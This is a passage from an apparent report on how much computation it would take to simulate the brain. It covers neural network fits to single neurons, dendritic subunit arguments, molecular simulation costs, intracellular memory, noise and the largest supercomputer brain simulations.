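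Statistical scores also treat all errors alike. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus told Open Philanthropy that they don't account for what a signal means, and gave the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. The decisive test would be to replace a neuron in a circuit with the simple model and see whether the circuit still does its job. Researchers can't run that test for most neurons because they don't know what the circuits do.

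### Why the inputs matter

Much of what researchers know about dendrites comes from tissue in a dish, where the cell receives almost no background activity and the experimenter stimulates a few synapses in a fixed order. In a living cortex, a neuron receives irregular input from a great many synapses at once. *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions* (Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues, 2018) compared the two situations in a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex.

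The comparison depended on the difference between two kinds of receptor that respond to glutamate, the main excitatory neurotransmitter. AMPA receptors open regardless of voltage. NMDA receptors pass much current only if the voltage of the surrounding membrane has already risen, and the current lasts for tens of milliseconds. The effect of a synapse with NMDA receptors therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses.

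Versions of the cell with different proportions of NMDA receptors behaved very differently when up to 40 synapses fired one after another. In one version the inputs together produced more than the sum of their separate effects, and in another they produced less. But when more than 800 synapses fired at lifelike rates, the voltages of these versions were nearly identical apart from a steady offset. The opposite happened with two versions that differed only in whether their NMDA receptors became less responsive after repeated use. They showed no difference under simple stimulation, but their voltages were only weakly correlated under lifelike input. So a neuron's behaviour in a dish may be a poor guide to how complex a model of it must be.

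Ujfalussy and colleagues did not have recordings of every input to a living neuron, so they constructed artificial inputs. They adjusted the timing and grouping of these inputs until the model's dendrites matched recordings from the visual cortex of living mice on three statistics, including how often the voltage rose to a long plateau. This match does not prove that the inputs were realistic, but the main results held when the team varied them.

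### Treating each branch as a unit

In 2003 Poirazi, Brannon and Mel tested whether a pyramidal neuron behaves like a small neural network. In their two-layer version, each dendritic branch adds up its own synaptic inputs and passes the total through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. The cell body then adds up the branches' outputs and applies a second sigmoid. In the one-layer version, the cell body adds up all the synaptic inputs directly, so it makes no difference whether two active synapses share a branch. Carlsmith reports that the two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variance in the responses of a detailed neuron model, against 82 percent for the one-layer network. Giving the branches their own sigmoids reduced the unexplained variance by two thirds. But according to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of what dendrites contribute to computation, early studies of this kind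 predicted average firing rates and left out the timing of spikes.

Ujfalussy and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from adding units under lifelike input. They predicted the voltage at the cell body with models that ranged from a single unit to 23 units in six layers, arranged like the dendritic tree. A single unit, which added up the inputs and applied at most one nonlinear function to the total, explained about 90 percent of the variance, and the 23-unit model explained 91.5 percent. In a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus, a single unit also explained more than 90 percent, and five units explained 95 percent. In a cerebellar granule cell, just adding up the inputs explained 95 percent.

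The active channels in the dendrites still affect how the neuron responds. When Ujfalussy and colleagues removed them, excitatory inputs had smaller and briefer effects. The channels mainly changed the size and duration of each input's effect, which a simple model can capture by adjusting its parameters, without extra arithmetic. Sending every input through both a fast and a slow pathway improved the predictions more than increasing the number of units from one to 23 had.

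Ujfalussy and colleagues had removed the spikes from the voltage that these models predicted. The extra units mainly helped predict large rises in voltage, which set off spikes, so the gain of 1.5 percentage points in variance explained may understate how much they would improve predictions of spikes.

### A seven-layer network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried the harder task of predicting, to the millisecond, when Hay and colleagues' model of a layer 5 cell would fire each spike.

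They first tried their method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a model that adds up its inputs, gradually leaks the total away, and spikes when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit predicted its output almost perfectly from the past 80 milliseconds of input from 100 synapses. For the Hay model, a long search through ordinary networks, both wide and deep, found none that fitted well. A temporal convolutional network, which computes its output at each millisecond from a window of past activity, did fit well, but it needed seven layers with 128 channels each. It explained 94.6 percent of the variance in voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts, and predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911.

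AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the network assigns a higher chance of a spike to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen millisecond without one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The percentage of correct predictions would be a useless measure because, if a neuron fires once a second, a model that never predicts a spike is right 99.9 percent of the time. A network that scores 0.99 can still make many errors. At that firing rate, wrongly flagging 0.2 percent of the silent milliseconds would produce about two false spikes for every real one, though some of these might be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late.

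The network's first layer has 1,278 inputs × 35 milliseconds × 128 channels, or 5.7 million weights. The other six layers have 128 × 35 × 128 each, or 3.4 million together. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* gives the same total of 9.2 million, taken from the published code. The network uses each weight once per simulated millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, so simulating one neuron takes 1.8e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 2e10, which gives 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. That is about 1.5 times the 1.3e21 FLOP/s needed to solve the Hay model's own equations.

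Almost all of the difficulty came from imitating the NMDA receptors, through which neighbouring synapses affect one another over tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the Hay model, an ordinary network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it, even though the model still had its branching dendrites and other ion channels.

Beniaguev and colleagues presented their network's size as an upper bound and published their data so that other researchers could look for a smaller network. Carlsmith did not treat the 2e21 figure as strong evidence, partly because a more thorough search might find a smaller network.

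### The same neuron with 8,104 parameters

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a far smaller one. A convolutional network has to learn a separate weight for each input at each of 35 past milliseconds. A neuron doesn't store its past that way, since an input raises the voltage and the effect then fades. Their model, the ELM neuron, copies this. It has about 20 memory units, each of which decays at its own rate, and updates each one every millisecond by the rule:

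m(t) = κ m(t−1) + λ(1 − κ) Δm(t)

Here m is the value in the memory unit and κ is the fraction of it that remains after one time step. κ equals exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the length of the step and τ is the unit's time constant, so a unit with a time constant of 25 milliseconds keeps 96 percent of its value from one millisecond to the next. A small neural network with one hidden layer computes the new contribution, Δm, from the recent input at every synapse and the current contents of the memory. The constant λ controls how quickly new input takes effect. A weighted sum of the memory units then gives the probability of a spike.

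This model reached the same accuracy with 53,000 parameters. A variant called Branch-ELM, which first adds up neighbouring synapses along 45 simulated branches, needed only 8,104 parameters. A smaller version with 5,329 still scored 0.9915. Spieler and colleagues plot the operations for their models but give no whole-brain figure, so the estimate in the table is based on two operations per parameter per millisecond, as for the convolutional network.

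| Model fitted to the Hay neuron | Parameters | AUC | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6e6 | 2.6e17 |
| Branch-ELM, smaller version | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1.1e7 | 1.1e18 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | about 0.992 | 1.6e7 | 1.6e18 |
| ELM | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 1.1e8 | 1.1e19 |
| LSTM, a standard recurrent network | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5.3e8 | 5.3e19 |
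| Seven-layer convolutional network | 9.2 million | 0.9911 | 1.8e10 | 1.8e21 |

The Branch-ELM takes less than a thousandth of the computation that the convolutional network does, and about an 800th of the computation needed to solve the Hay model's equations. Updating the decaying input at every synapse might double the computation for the smallest models. So the 2e21 estimate mostly reflected a poor choice of network, and it is no longer good evidence that simulating dendrites takes a lot of computation.

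The simplest model, the integrate-and-fire neuron, still does badly, with more than three times the voltage error of the smaller Branch-ELM. Spieler and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply when they removed the hidden layer, so that inputs could only add up, or when they left fewer than 10 to 20 memory units. A point neuron, a model that ignores the cell's shape and treats it as one electrical unit, usually has one or two. To reproduce this cell's spikes to the millisecond, a model needs to represent some of what happens in the dendrites.

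If the 16 billion cortical neurons were the only ones that needed a Branch-ELM, simulating them would take 2.6e17 FLOP/s, which is within a factor of three of the top of Carlsmith's range. The cerebellar granule cells would add little, because summing their inputs predicts their output well. The estimate could be too low, because real cortical neurons can have several times as many inputs as the 1,278 modeled, and these models do not learn while they run.

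All these models are fitted to a biophysical model, so they can only be as faithful to a living neuron as that model is. Spieler and colleagues add that the number of parameters needed depends on how close a fit one accepts, and the threshold of 0.991 was simply the one Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed.

### The limit set by the tree

Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, suggested a reason to expect dendrites to take little computing power to model that does not depend on any particular model fit. Many forms of dendritic computation add up a group of inputs and apply a nonlinear function to the total. Because the branches only merge on the way to the cell body, a thousand inputs can be combined this way at most 999 times before a single signal is left.

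Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, counting one operation per addition and ten per nonlinear function. A point neuron adds up all the inputs and applies one function, which takes 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 operations. A more detailed model divides the inputs among ten dendritic subunits with 100 inputs each. Each subunit takes 100 + 10 operations, and the cell body needs ten additions and a final function, so the total is 10 × 110 + 20 = 1,120. This model uses 11 percent more operations than the point neuron, and it can respond differently to inputs that arrive together on one branch.

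Each further subunit adds 11 operations. Even with as many subunits as inputs, this adds only 11,000 operations, about eleven times the point neuron's original operation count. The number of added operations has no such limit in a network that ignores the tree. If all ten subunits received all 1,000 inputs, the total would be 10,120. The seven-layer network did this on a larger scale, with every channel in its first layer receiving input from every synapse. The Branch-ELM saves most of its parameters by first adding up inputs along branches, which works only if the modeller knows which synapses are neighbours. Its accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues scrambled the order of the inputs.

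The argument weakens once an estimate counts synapses differently. It compares the subunits with 1,000 additions at every time step, but the usual low estimates charge for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each input fires once a second, 1,000 inputs deliver on average one spike per millisecond and so cost one operation. The subunits' voltages keep changing between spikes, and if a program has to update them every millisecond, they account for nearly the whole bill:

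| Subunits per neuron | Operations per step, counting every input | Operations per millisecond, counting only arriving spikes | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons, counting only arriving spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,010 | 11 | 1.1e15 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 121 | 1.2e16 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 1,111 | 1.1e17 |
| 1,000 | 12,010 | 11,011 | 1.1e18 |

Compared with a point neuron, a neuron with 100 subunits needs roughly twice as much computation by the first count and 100 times as much by the second. A program could skip most of the updates if it had a rule for the voltage between spikes that took little computation, which Carlsmith thinks may be possible.

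The number of subunits matters a great deal. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected a few to be enough, and Baccus recalled an estimate of about five from Bartlett Mel, one of Poirazi's co-authors. But Shaul Druckmann was sceptical of treating dendrites as small networks at all. Spikes can travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites, which lets branches influence one another in a way that a one-way tree leaves out. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine when a neuron fires.

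### Human neurons

Human cortical neurons have larger dendrites than the Hay model's rat cell. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews models built from tissue removed during surgery for epilepsy or tumours. In one comparison, a human layer 2/3 cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven dendritic spikes at once, and the corresponding rat cell could produce 14. If each stands for one subunit, the count of 11 operations per subunit gives 286 operations per millisecond for the human cell and 165 for the rat, a difference of less than a factor of two.

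Ido Aizenbud and colleagues used artificial networks to compare human and rat neurons in a study published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Their preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, defines a Functional Complexity Index, which is higher when a network has more trouble predicting a neuron's output. According to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition*, they simulated more than a day of activity for each cell model, then trained a network with three layers of 128 units to predict its spikes to the millisecond. Human cells scored significantly higher than rat cells. The researchers traced the difference mainly to the area and branching of the dendrites and to the density and nonlinearity of the NMDA receptors.

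The index can't be converted into FLOP/s because it measures how badly a network of fixed size predicts a cell, not how much larger the network would have to be to predict it well. Shapira and colleagues show that networks of every depth they tested predicted the rat cell better than the human one, so human cells probably need larger models. But using the same kind of network led to a thousandfold overestimate of the computation needed to model the rat cell. Fitting an ELM neuron to the human cells and counting its parameters would be more informative.

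Human dendrites may also do something that the rat model lacks. In 2020, Gidon and colleagues reported calcium-driven dendritic spikes that are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and shrink as the input gets stronger. A branch like this can compute "exclusive or", responding to either of two inputs but not to both together. A unit that adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold cannot do this, because if each input alone is enough to pass a positive threshold, the two together are too.

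Neural network researchers had thought that this function required more than one layer of units, so the discovery expands what a single neuron might do. It adds much less to the computation needed to simulate one, because a modeller can replace the sigmoid in a subunit with a function that rises and then falls, which takes a similar number of operations to evaluate. The discovery matters more as a reason to be cautious about the fits. Hay and colleagues built their model nine years earlier, so no network trained on it had to reproduce such a spike.

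### What a hard-to-predict neuron can do

In *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, St Jules (2021) concluded from Beniaguev and colleagues' results that people had probably underestimated the computing power of animal brains relative to artificial networks. AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, a press notice for Aizenbud and colleagues' study, credits a single human neuron with "computational capabilities equivalent to those of a deep neural network", and gives telling cats from dogs as an example of such computation.

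The fits do not show that a neuron can do everything a deep network can. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane cannot do what a supercomputer does, even though it may take a supercomputer to predict one. A deep network can classify images because training can set its millions of weights to almost anything. In these experiments, training set the weights to imitate one cell, so the results show only that the network behaves like the cell with those weights. The experiments did not test whether the cell could behave like the network with other weights.

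A neuron's function may also be much simpler than its physics. For example, one neuron in the locust helps the animal jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think that the currents in this cell's dendrites and body compute logarithms, a multiplication and an addition. A machine that had to dodge objects could do that arithmetic directly, without simulating any currents, but an emulation could not.

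Some evidence suggests that a neuron-like device can do more. Spieler and colleagues trained a single ELM neuron to decide whether a path connects two dots in an image that it received one pixel at a time. It was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But this version had 150 memory units, while the one that imitated the Hay cell had about 20, and they trained it by a method that neuroscientists do not consider biologically plausible. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about what real neurons can learn.

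To test whether a simpler neuron model is enough, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a living layer 5 neuron a task that a seven-layer network can perform, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence that simple neuron models leave out too much. Paul Christiano told Open Philanthropy that he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do it.

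## Estimating compute from molecules

The neuron models described so far do not learn as they run. In a living neuron, chemical reactions strengthen and weaken synapses, add and remove channels, and switch genes on and off. A machine that learns as well as a person needs the useful effects of these reactions, and the most literal way to get them is to simulate the molecules. Published estimates based on molecules range from about 1e21 to 1e43 operations per second. The low end is similar to the compute needed for a detailed electrical model of every dendrite.

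### Concentrations, reactions and atoms

The cheapest kind of molecular simulation tracks concentrations. Take calcium that has entered a dendritic spine, the small bulb on a dendrite where an excitatory synapse usually sits. Some of the calcium binds to proteins. If c is the concentration of free calcium, b that of unoccupied protein and p that of protein with calcium attached, then:

dp/dt = k_on c b − k_off p

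k_on measures how readily calcium and protein bind, and k_off measures how often they separate. At each time step, a program evaluates an equation like this for every reaction and updates the concentrations. It models the spread of calcium by dividing the spine into small cubes and moving calcium from cubes with higher concentrations to neighbours with lower ones.

A molecular simulation needs a rate constant for every reaction and a starting concentration for every molecule. The Blue Brain Project (2022) combined published measurements of proteins and small molecules into the Brain Molecular Atlas, a database for simulations. Linssen and Koene warn that each extra variable requires more data, and that the time to fit a model rises drastically with the number of interacting variables.

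Concentrations can be misleading when a space contains few molecules, because chance then matters. A dendritic spine of 0.1 cubic microns, at a typical resting calcium concentration of 100 nanomolar, contains six free calcium ions. In the 1970s, Daniel Gillespie published an algorithm that keeps whole-number counts of molecules and simulates one random reaction at a time.

Suppose the spine now contains 60 free calcium ions, 100 unoccupied protein molecules and 20 with calcium attached. With plausible rate constants, bindings happen at 10,000 per second, separations at 2,000, and pumps remove calcium at 3,000. One step of the algorithm goes as follows:

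1. Add the rates, which gives 15,000 reactions per second.
2. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1, and set the waiting time to ln(1/r) / 15,000 seconds. If r is 0.30, the next reaction happens after 0.080 milliseconds.
3. Draw another random number to choose the reaction. Each reaction gets a share of the range in proportion to its rate, so numbers up to 0.667 mean a binding, those from there to 0.8 a separation, and the rest a removal. A draw of 0.72 means a separation.
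4. Update the counts to 61 free ions, 101 unoccupied proteins and 19 occupied ones. Recompute the rates, which become about 10,270, 1,900 and 3,050, and start again.

This version has no fixed time step, but it treats the spine as a well-stirred mixture. If the location of each protein matters, the program has to store its position and move it a small random distance at every time step. A typical protein moves about 8 nanometres in a microsecond, slightly more than its own width. With much longer steps, it could jump past a molecule it would have collided with.

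Molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms. At each time step of about 1 femtosecond, the program computes the force on every atom from its neighbours, divides by the atom's mass to get its acceleration, and updates its velocity and position.

### The cost of one synapse

The table gives rough estimates of the compute needed to simulate one spine of 0.1 cubic microns. Cells contain about 3 million protein molecules per cubic micron, so the spine has about 3e5 protein molecules. It also has about 1e10 atoms, mostly in water. The figures for operations per part are guesses, in line with the 1,000 that Sandberg and Bostrom used for their molecular levels.

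| What the simulation tracks | Parts in one spine | Operations per part per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s per spine | FLOP/s for 1e15 spines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrations, spine well mixed | 1 | 1,000 | 1e4 | 1e7 | 1e22 |
| Random reactions, spine well mixed | 3e5 proteins | 100 per reaction | 10 reactions per protein | 3e8 | 3e23 |
| Concentrations in 1,000 cubes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1e6 | 1e12 | 1e27 |
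| Position of every protein | 3e5 | 1,000 | 1e6 | 3e14 | 3e29 |
| Position of every atom | 1e10 | 1,000 | 1e15 | 1e28 | 1e43 |

Dividing the spine into cubes multiplies the number of parts by 1,000. It also cuts the time step by a factor of 100, because calcium crosses a cube 46 nanometres wide within a few microseconds. An implicit method could take longer steps, but each would require more arithmetic. Simulating atoms instead of proteins multiplies the number of parts by about 30,000 and the number of steps by a billion. At the atomic level, the Fugaku supercomputer, running at full efficiency, would need more than nine months to simulate one millisecond of one synapse.

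Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 operations for each spike that arrives at a synapse, and a synapse receives at most about one spike per second on average. Tracking concentrations in even a well-mixed spine takes at least 100,000 times as many operations. The table also leaves out most of the brain's volume, since 1e15 such spines would fill less than a tenth of it.

### What the published estimates count

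In 2018, Markram estimated that a molecular simulation of the brain would take about 4e29 FLOP/s, or 4e14 FLOP/s for each of the 1e15 synapses he assumed. The per-synapse figure is close to the computation needed to track every protein's position in microsecond steps, though other combinations of parts and steps would give the same total. Markram (2006) said that computing speeds had grown by over 250 trillion FLOP/s since the first machines, and the molecular simulation would require more than that for every synapse. Such a simulation would perform roughly 4e29 operations per second, but the estimate doesn't show that the brain's tasks require simulating its molecules.

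Other estimates count molecules without working out how much compute a simulation would need. Kurzweil had multiplied 1e11 neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 calculations per second to get 2e16. In *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation* (2002), the philosopher Thagard objected that this left out chemistry. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules, each of which might count as a small processor, and a neuron that triggers hormone release might influence a million others. From these numbers he got 1e23 calculations per second. Carlsmith lists the estimate as 1e21.

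Neither total follows from Thagard's factors. He gives a billion proteins times 100 billion neurons as 1e17, but the product is 1e20, which would raise his total to 1e26. None of the factors is a rate, so the result is a number of possible connections, not calculations per second. He also multiplies the million hormonal links by the number of proteins in each neuron, although those links belong to the neuron as a whole. He conceded that counting each protein as a processor might not be legitimate and that he did not know how to estimate the hormonal links. He compared models to maps, which need different amounts of detail for different purposes, and did not think every model of the mind had to include molecules.

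Jack Tuszynski's 2006 estimate of 1e21 FLOP/s is based on the states of microtubules, protein tubes that stiffen a cell and serve as tracks for transport. They are built from pairs of tubulin proteins. In the passage that Carlsmith quotes, Tuszynski gives each pair four states from its tails, at least four from the electrons inside it, and at least two from a chemical reaction. Multiplied together, these make 32 states, or five bits of memory. Converting memory to operations per second also requires an assumption about how often the states change. A total of 1e21 FLOP/s corresponds to 1e10 changes per second in each neuron. If a neuron has 1e8 tubulin pairs, each pair changes 100 times a second. If each pair instead changed once per nanosecond, the total would be 1e28 FLOP/s.

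Molecules change state constantly whether or not they compute anything. *Biological "Machine Code"*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, calculates that the molecules in a tablespoon of water go through 1.2e37 orientations per second. That is tens of millions of times Markram's figure for the brain, yet the water performs no task that would require so much computing power. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell affects what the brain does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. Neither Thagard nor Tuszynski tests for such an effect when counting.

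The best-known quantum proposal also involves microtubules. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think that microtubules perform quantum computation, which relies on a system being in a combination of several states at once. If so, FLOP/s might be the wrong unit, and Penrose has argued separately that no ordinary computer could reproduce human understanding. Max Tegmark objected in 1999 that interactions with the surrounding molecules would destroy such combinations, a process called decoherence, within about 1e-13 seconds, which is ten billion times shorter than a spike. Hameroff and colleagues replied in 2002 that other assumptions give 1e-5 to 1e-4 seconds, but this is still much shorter than a spike. Carlsmith leaves quantum effects out of his estimates, and there is little reason to include them without evidence that neurons use them.

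### Memory inside the cell

The evidence for ordinary chemical computation is much better. *Protein molecules as computational elements in living cells* (Bray, 1995) describes circuits of proteins that amplify signals, combine them and store information. In single-celled organisms, these circuits control behaviour in place of a nervous system. *Molecular computation in neurons* (Bhalla, 2014) argues that neurons contain an "enormous and largely hidden layer of molecular computation". One of its functions is to select which patterns of input are remembered.

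A chemical memory has to outlast the molecules that form it, because cells keep replacing their proteins. A switch that maintains itself can do this. Calcium activates an enzyme called CaMKII, and active units can then activate their neighbours by attaching phosphate groups to them. Other enzymes remove the phosphates. If only a few units are active, these enzymes remove phosphates faster than the units add them, and the switch turns off. Above a threshold number, the active units can add phosphates fast enough to keep the switch on after the calcium has gone, even while the cell replaces individual units.

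Simulating all those reactions takes a lot of compute, but a model that only has to reproduce the switch's effect can store one bit and a rule for changing it. Bhalla's estimate is closer to a count of such simple updates. Carlsmith reports it as about 1e6 chemical computations per second per neuron, or 1e17 per second for the whole brain. With 10,000 synapses per neuron, that is 100 computations per synapse per second, whereas tracking the concentrations in one well-mixed spine takes 1e7 FLOP/s. Each of Bhalla's computations may take more than one FLOP. If each takes ten, the total is 1e18 FLOP/s, slightly above Carlsmith's range.

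Some experiments suggest that cells can learn without relying only on synaptic weights. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues trained Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the cerebellum, in ferrets. They directly stimulated the cells' input fibres and blocked nearby interneurons with drugs. The cells still learned to change their firing after a particular delay of up to hundreds of milliseconds. The input contained no matching pattern in time, so the team concluded that the timing mechanism lies inside the cell. In 2024, Kukushkin and colleagues showed that non-neuronal human cells respond more strongly, and for longer, to several spaced chemical pulses than to the same exposure in a single block, similar to the effect of spaced study on human memory.

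These results undermine the assumption that a model needs to adjust only its synaptic weights, but they don't show that the extra memory is large. A modeller could reproduce a learned delay with a few additional variables per cell, and a preference for spaced pulses with a few slowly decaying ones. But nobody has shown that these variables capture everything a cell stores. Eric Jonas, an expert whom Carlsmith consulted, was not convinced by any argument he had heard for a limit on how much information a neuron can store.

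### Learning through ion channels

Konrad Kording, another of these experts, suggested that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. A neuron has far more channels than synapses, so counting each channel as a learned parameter would make the compute estimate much higher. He also thinks the calculations behind learning probably involve many factors across the whole cell. He said researchers pay little attention to channel plasticity because current techniques are very bad at measuring it.

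A model of a neuron has fewer numbers to learn than the neuron has channels. Channels of one type in the same short stretch of dendrite are largely interchangeable, so the model can store how many there are instead of treating each separately. A neuron modeled as 1,000 compartments with twenty channel types would have 20,000 adjustable numbers, only twice its number of synapses if it has 10,000 of them.

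Channel plasticity makes a bigger difference to the model of the neuron. The small networks that imitate Hay and colleagues' layer 5 cell with so little compute were fitted to a cell with fixed channels. If the brain learns by changing the channels, the modeller would need to refit the network whenever they change, or find a network that changes in the same way. Returning to a compartmental model would take roughly 1e21 FLOP/s, not counting the compute for learning.

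By comparison, the learning rule may take little computation. Artificial networks commonly learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then adjusts the weights to reduce it. Learning this way takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network alone, and Kording and two other experts favoured a factor of about this size. However, Carlsmith considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in this kind of estimate.

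### Chemicals that spread and cells that are not neurons

Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules such as oxytocin that drift through the surrounding tissue. In 2019, Smith and colleagues found genetic evidence for dozens of neuropeptide networks that directly connect all cortical neurons. Neuropeptides can change how a circuit responds to the same input, and Thagard notes that their effects can last for hours or days.

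Neuropeptides take little compute to model if they act as rarely and as broadly as they seem to. According to work by Leng and Ludwig that Carlsmith cites, releasing one packet of neuropeptide takes several hundred spikes, and an oxytocin neuron releases about one packet every few seconds. If all 1e11 neurons released a packet every three seconds, and each release affected 1,000 nearby neurons, with ten operations needed for each affected neuron, the total would be about 3e14 FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador expects such global signals to add little computation even if they are very important to what the brain does.

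Astrocytes, glial cells that wrap around synapses, may be harder to dismiss. Mu and colleagues reported in 2019 that astrocytes in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions aren't working, and then cause it to change its behaviour. This shows that glia can take part in a task, but the computation is only a running total and a threshold, which takes very few operations.

Other astrocytes may do more, since they can detect activity at a single synapse and some of their responses follow neural activity by only about 120 milliseconds. If astrocytes monitored all 1e15 synapses and a model updated each contact ten times a second, the model would need 1e16 FLOP/s at one operation per update, or 1e18 at 100 operations. Carlsmith expects glia to add little, partly because a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron. He admits that energy is an imperfect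 guide, since a process that uses very little energy in the brain can still take a lot of computation to model.

A machine also doesn't necessarily have to simulate every molecule that affects intelligence. Linssen and Koene cite a common variant of the COMT gene that researchers have associated with better working memory. The gene's protein breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, so a model might only need to change how long dopamine lasts to include the variant's effect.

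### When slow processes are expensive

Most of these low estimates depend on the chemistry being slow, because a model can update a slow process less often. Diffusion takes time, many chemical reactions in synapses last for seconds, and biologists call a gene's response rapid if it switches on within minutes.

The number of processes matters as much as their speed. If each of the 3e5 proteins in every spine stored separate information that the brain used, one operation per protein per second would require 3e20 FLOP/s. Adam Marblestone, a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, found it hard to rule out that there are enough slow processes to make up for their low speed. The 3e20 figure is likely far too high because most of those proteins are probably copies doing the same job, not because diffusion is slow.

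Slow and fast processes also interact. Eve Marder told Open Philanthropy that researchers tend to separate short-term from long-term changes partly because their experiments and computers are limited, and that the brain does not separate them. A synapse may change its strength only occasionally, but the chemistry that determines whether it changes has to respond to individual spikes. In one form of learning, the outcome depends on whether the receiving neuron fires a few milliseconds before or after the incoming spike, so a model that updated this chemistry once a second could not distinguish the two cases.

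The extra computation need not be large. Benna and Fusi proposed in 2016 that each synapse contains several linked variables, some fast and some slow, which let it learn quickly without overwriting old memories. When Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 such variables per synapse to an artificial network in 2018, its running time increased by a factor of only 1.5 to 2. However, running time is an unreliable measure of how much arithmetic a network performs, and Carlsmith allows for up to a 30-fold increase in FLOP/s.

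Counting the bits a neuron receives and sends cannot by itself set a limit on its internal computation, because a small input can require a great deal of work. Some experts take the small amount of information going in and out as a sign that this computation is simple. But Carlsmith gives the example of a number about 800 bits long that took roughly 900 years of processor time to factor. A neuron may receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits every second, though it presumably does not factor large numbers.

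### The argument from noise

Anders Sandberg argued in 2013 that a brain would behave erratically if its functioning depended on microscopic details, because molecules move at random. The random opening of ion channels alone can shift spikes by milliseconds. Since people act reliably anyway, a model could replace the exact random events with others that have the same statistics.

A 2004 study of the crustacean stomach circuit supports this. Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model with different synaptic strengths and cell properties, and found that very different combinations could produce similar rhythms. So a real circuit probably doesn't need one exact set of molecular quantities to keep its rhythm, though Marder's point about smooth transitions between rhythms still applies.

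Noise also limits how precisely a synapse can store its strength. In 2015, Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths. A machine would need very few digits to represent a synapse's strength, however many molecules the synapse uses to maintain it.

Sandberg's argument is strong against simulating the path of every atom, and fairly strong against tracking the position of every protein, because heat continually changes both. It is weaker against tracking chemical switches, which exist to preserve information despite noise. Noise limits the precision of each variable but not how many variables a model needs, and a neuron could contain a great many reliable switches built from unreliable molecules. Carlsmith notes that several experts expect noise to put an upper bound on the brain's computation, but he did not know how to calculate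 one. Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness of its synapses in complicated ways. If it does, a simple random draw would not be an adequate replacement.

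## Comparing the estimates with simulations that have been run

Researchers have run large brain simulations on supercomputers since the 2000s, and the running times can be used to check estimates that multiply assumed numbers of parts, operations and time steps. Multiplying a simulation's slowdown (the number of seconds the computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity) by its sustained speed (the number of floating point operations the computer performs per second during the run) gives the computing power needed to run the same program in real time.

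Figures for a machine's sustained speed are often hard to find, so people tend to use its peak speed, which it reaches only if its processors never have to wait for data. In brain simulations, processors spend most of their time waiting, so an extrapolation from peak speed can be too high by a factor of fifty or more.

### The largest runs

The table lists some of the largest simulations of mammalian brain tissue, along with an influential smaller one. A dash marks a missing figure.

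| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Seconds per second of brain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, cat scale (2009) | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | point | Blue Gene/P, 147,456 processors | 643 for each spike per second of average firing |
| K computer (2013) | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | point | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 2,482 |
| Blue Brain, rat cortex (2015) | 31,000 | 37 million | many compartments | Blue Gene/Q | – |
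| RIKEN, human scale (2022) | 45 billion | 35 trillion | point | Fugaku | – |
| Fudan, human scale (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point | 14,012 graphics processors | – |
| Blue Brain's later rat cortex | 4.2 million | 13.2 billion | many compartments | – | – |
| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | at most 32 |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – |

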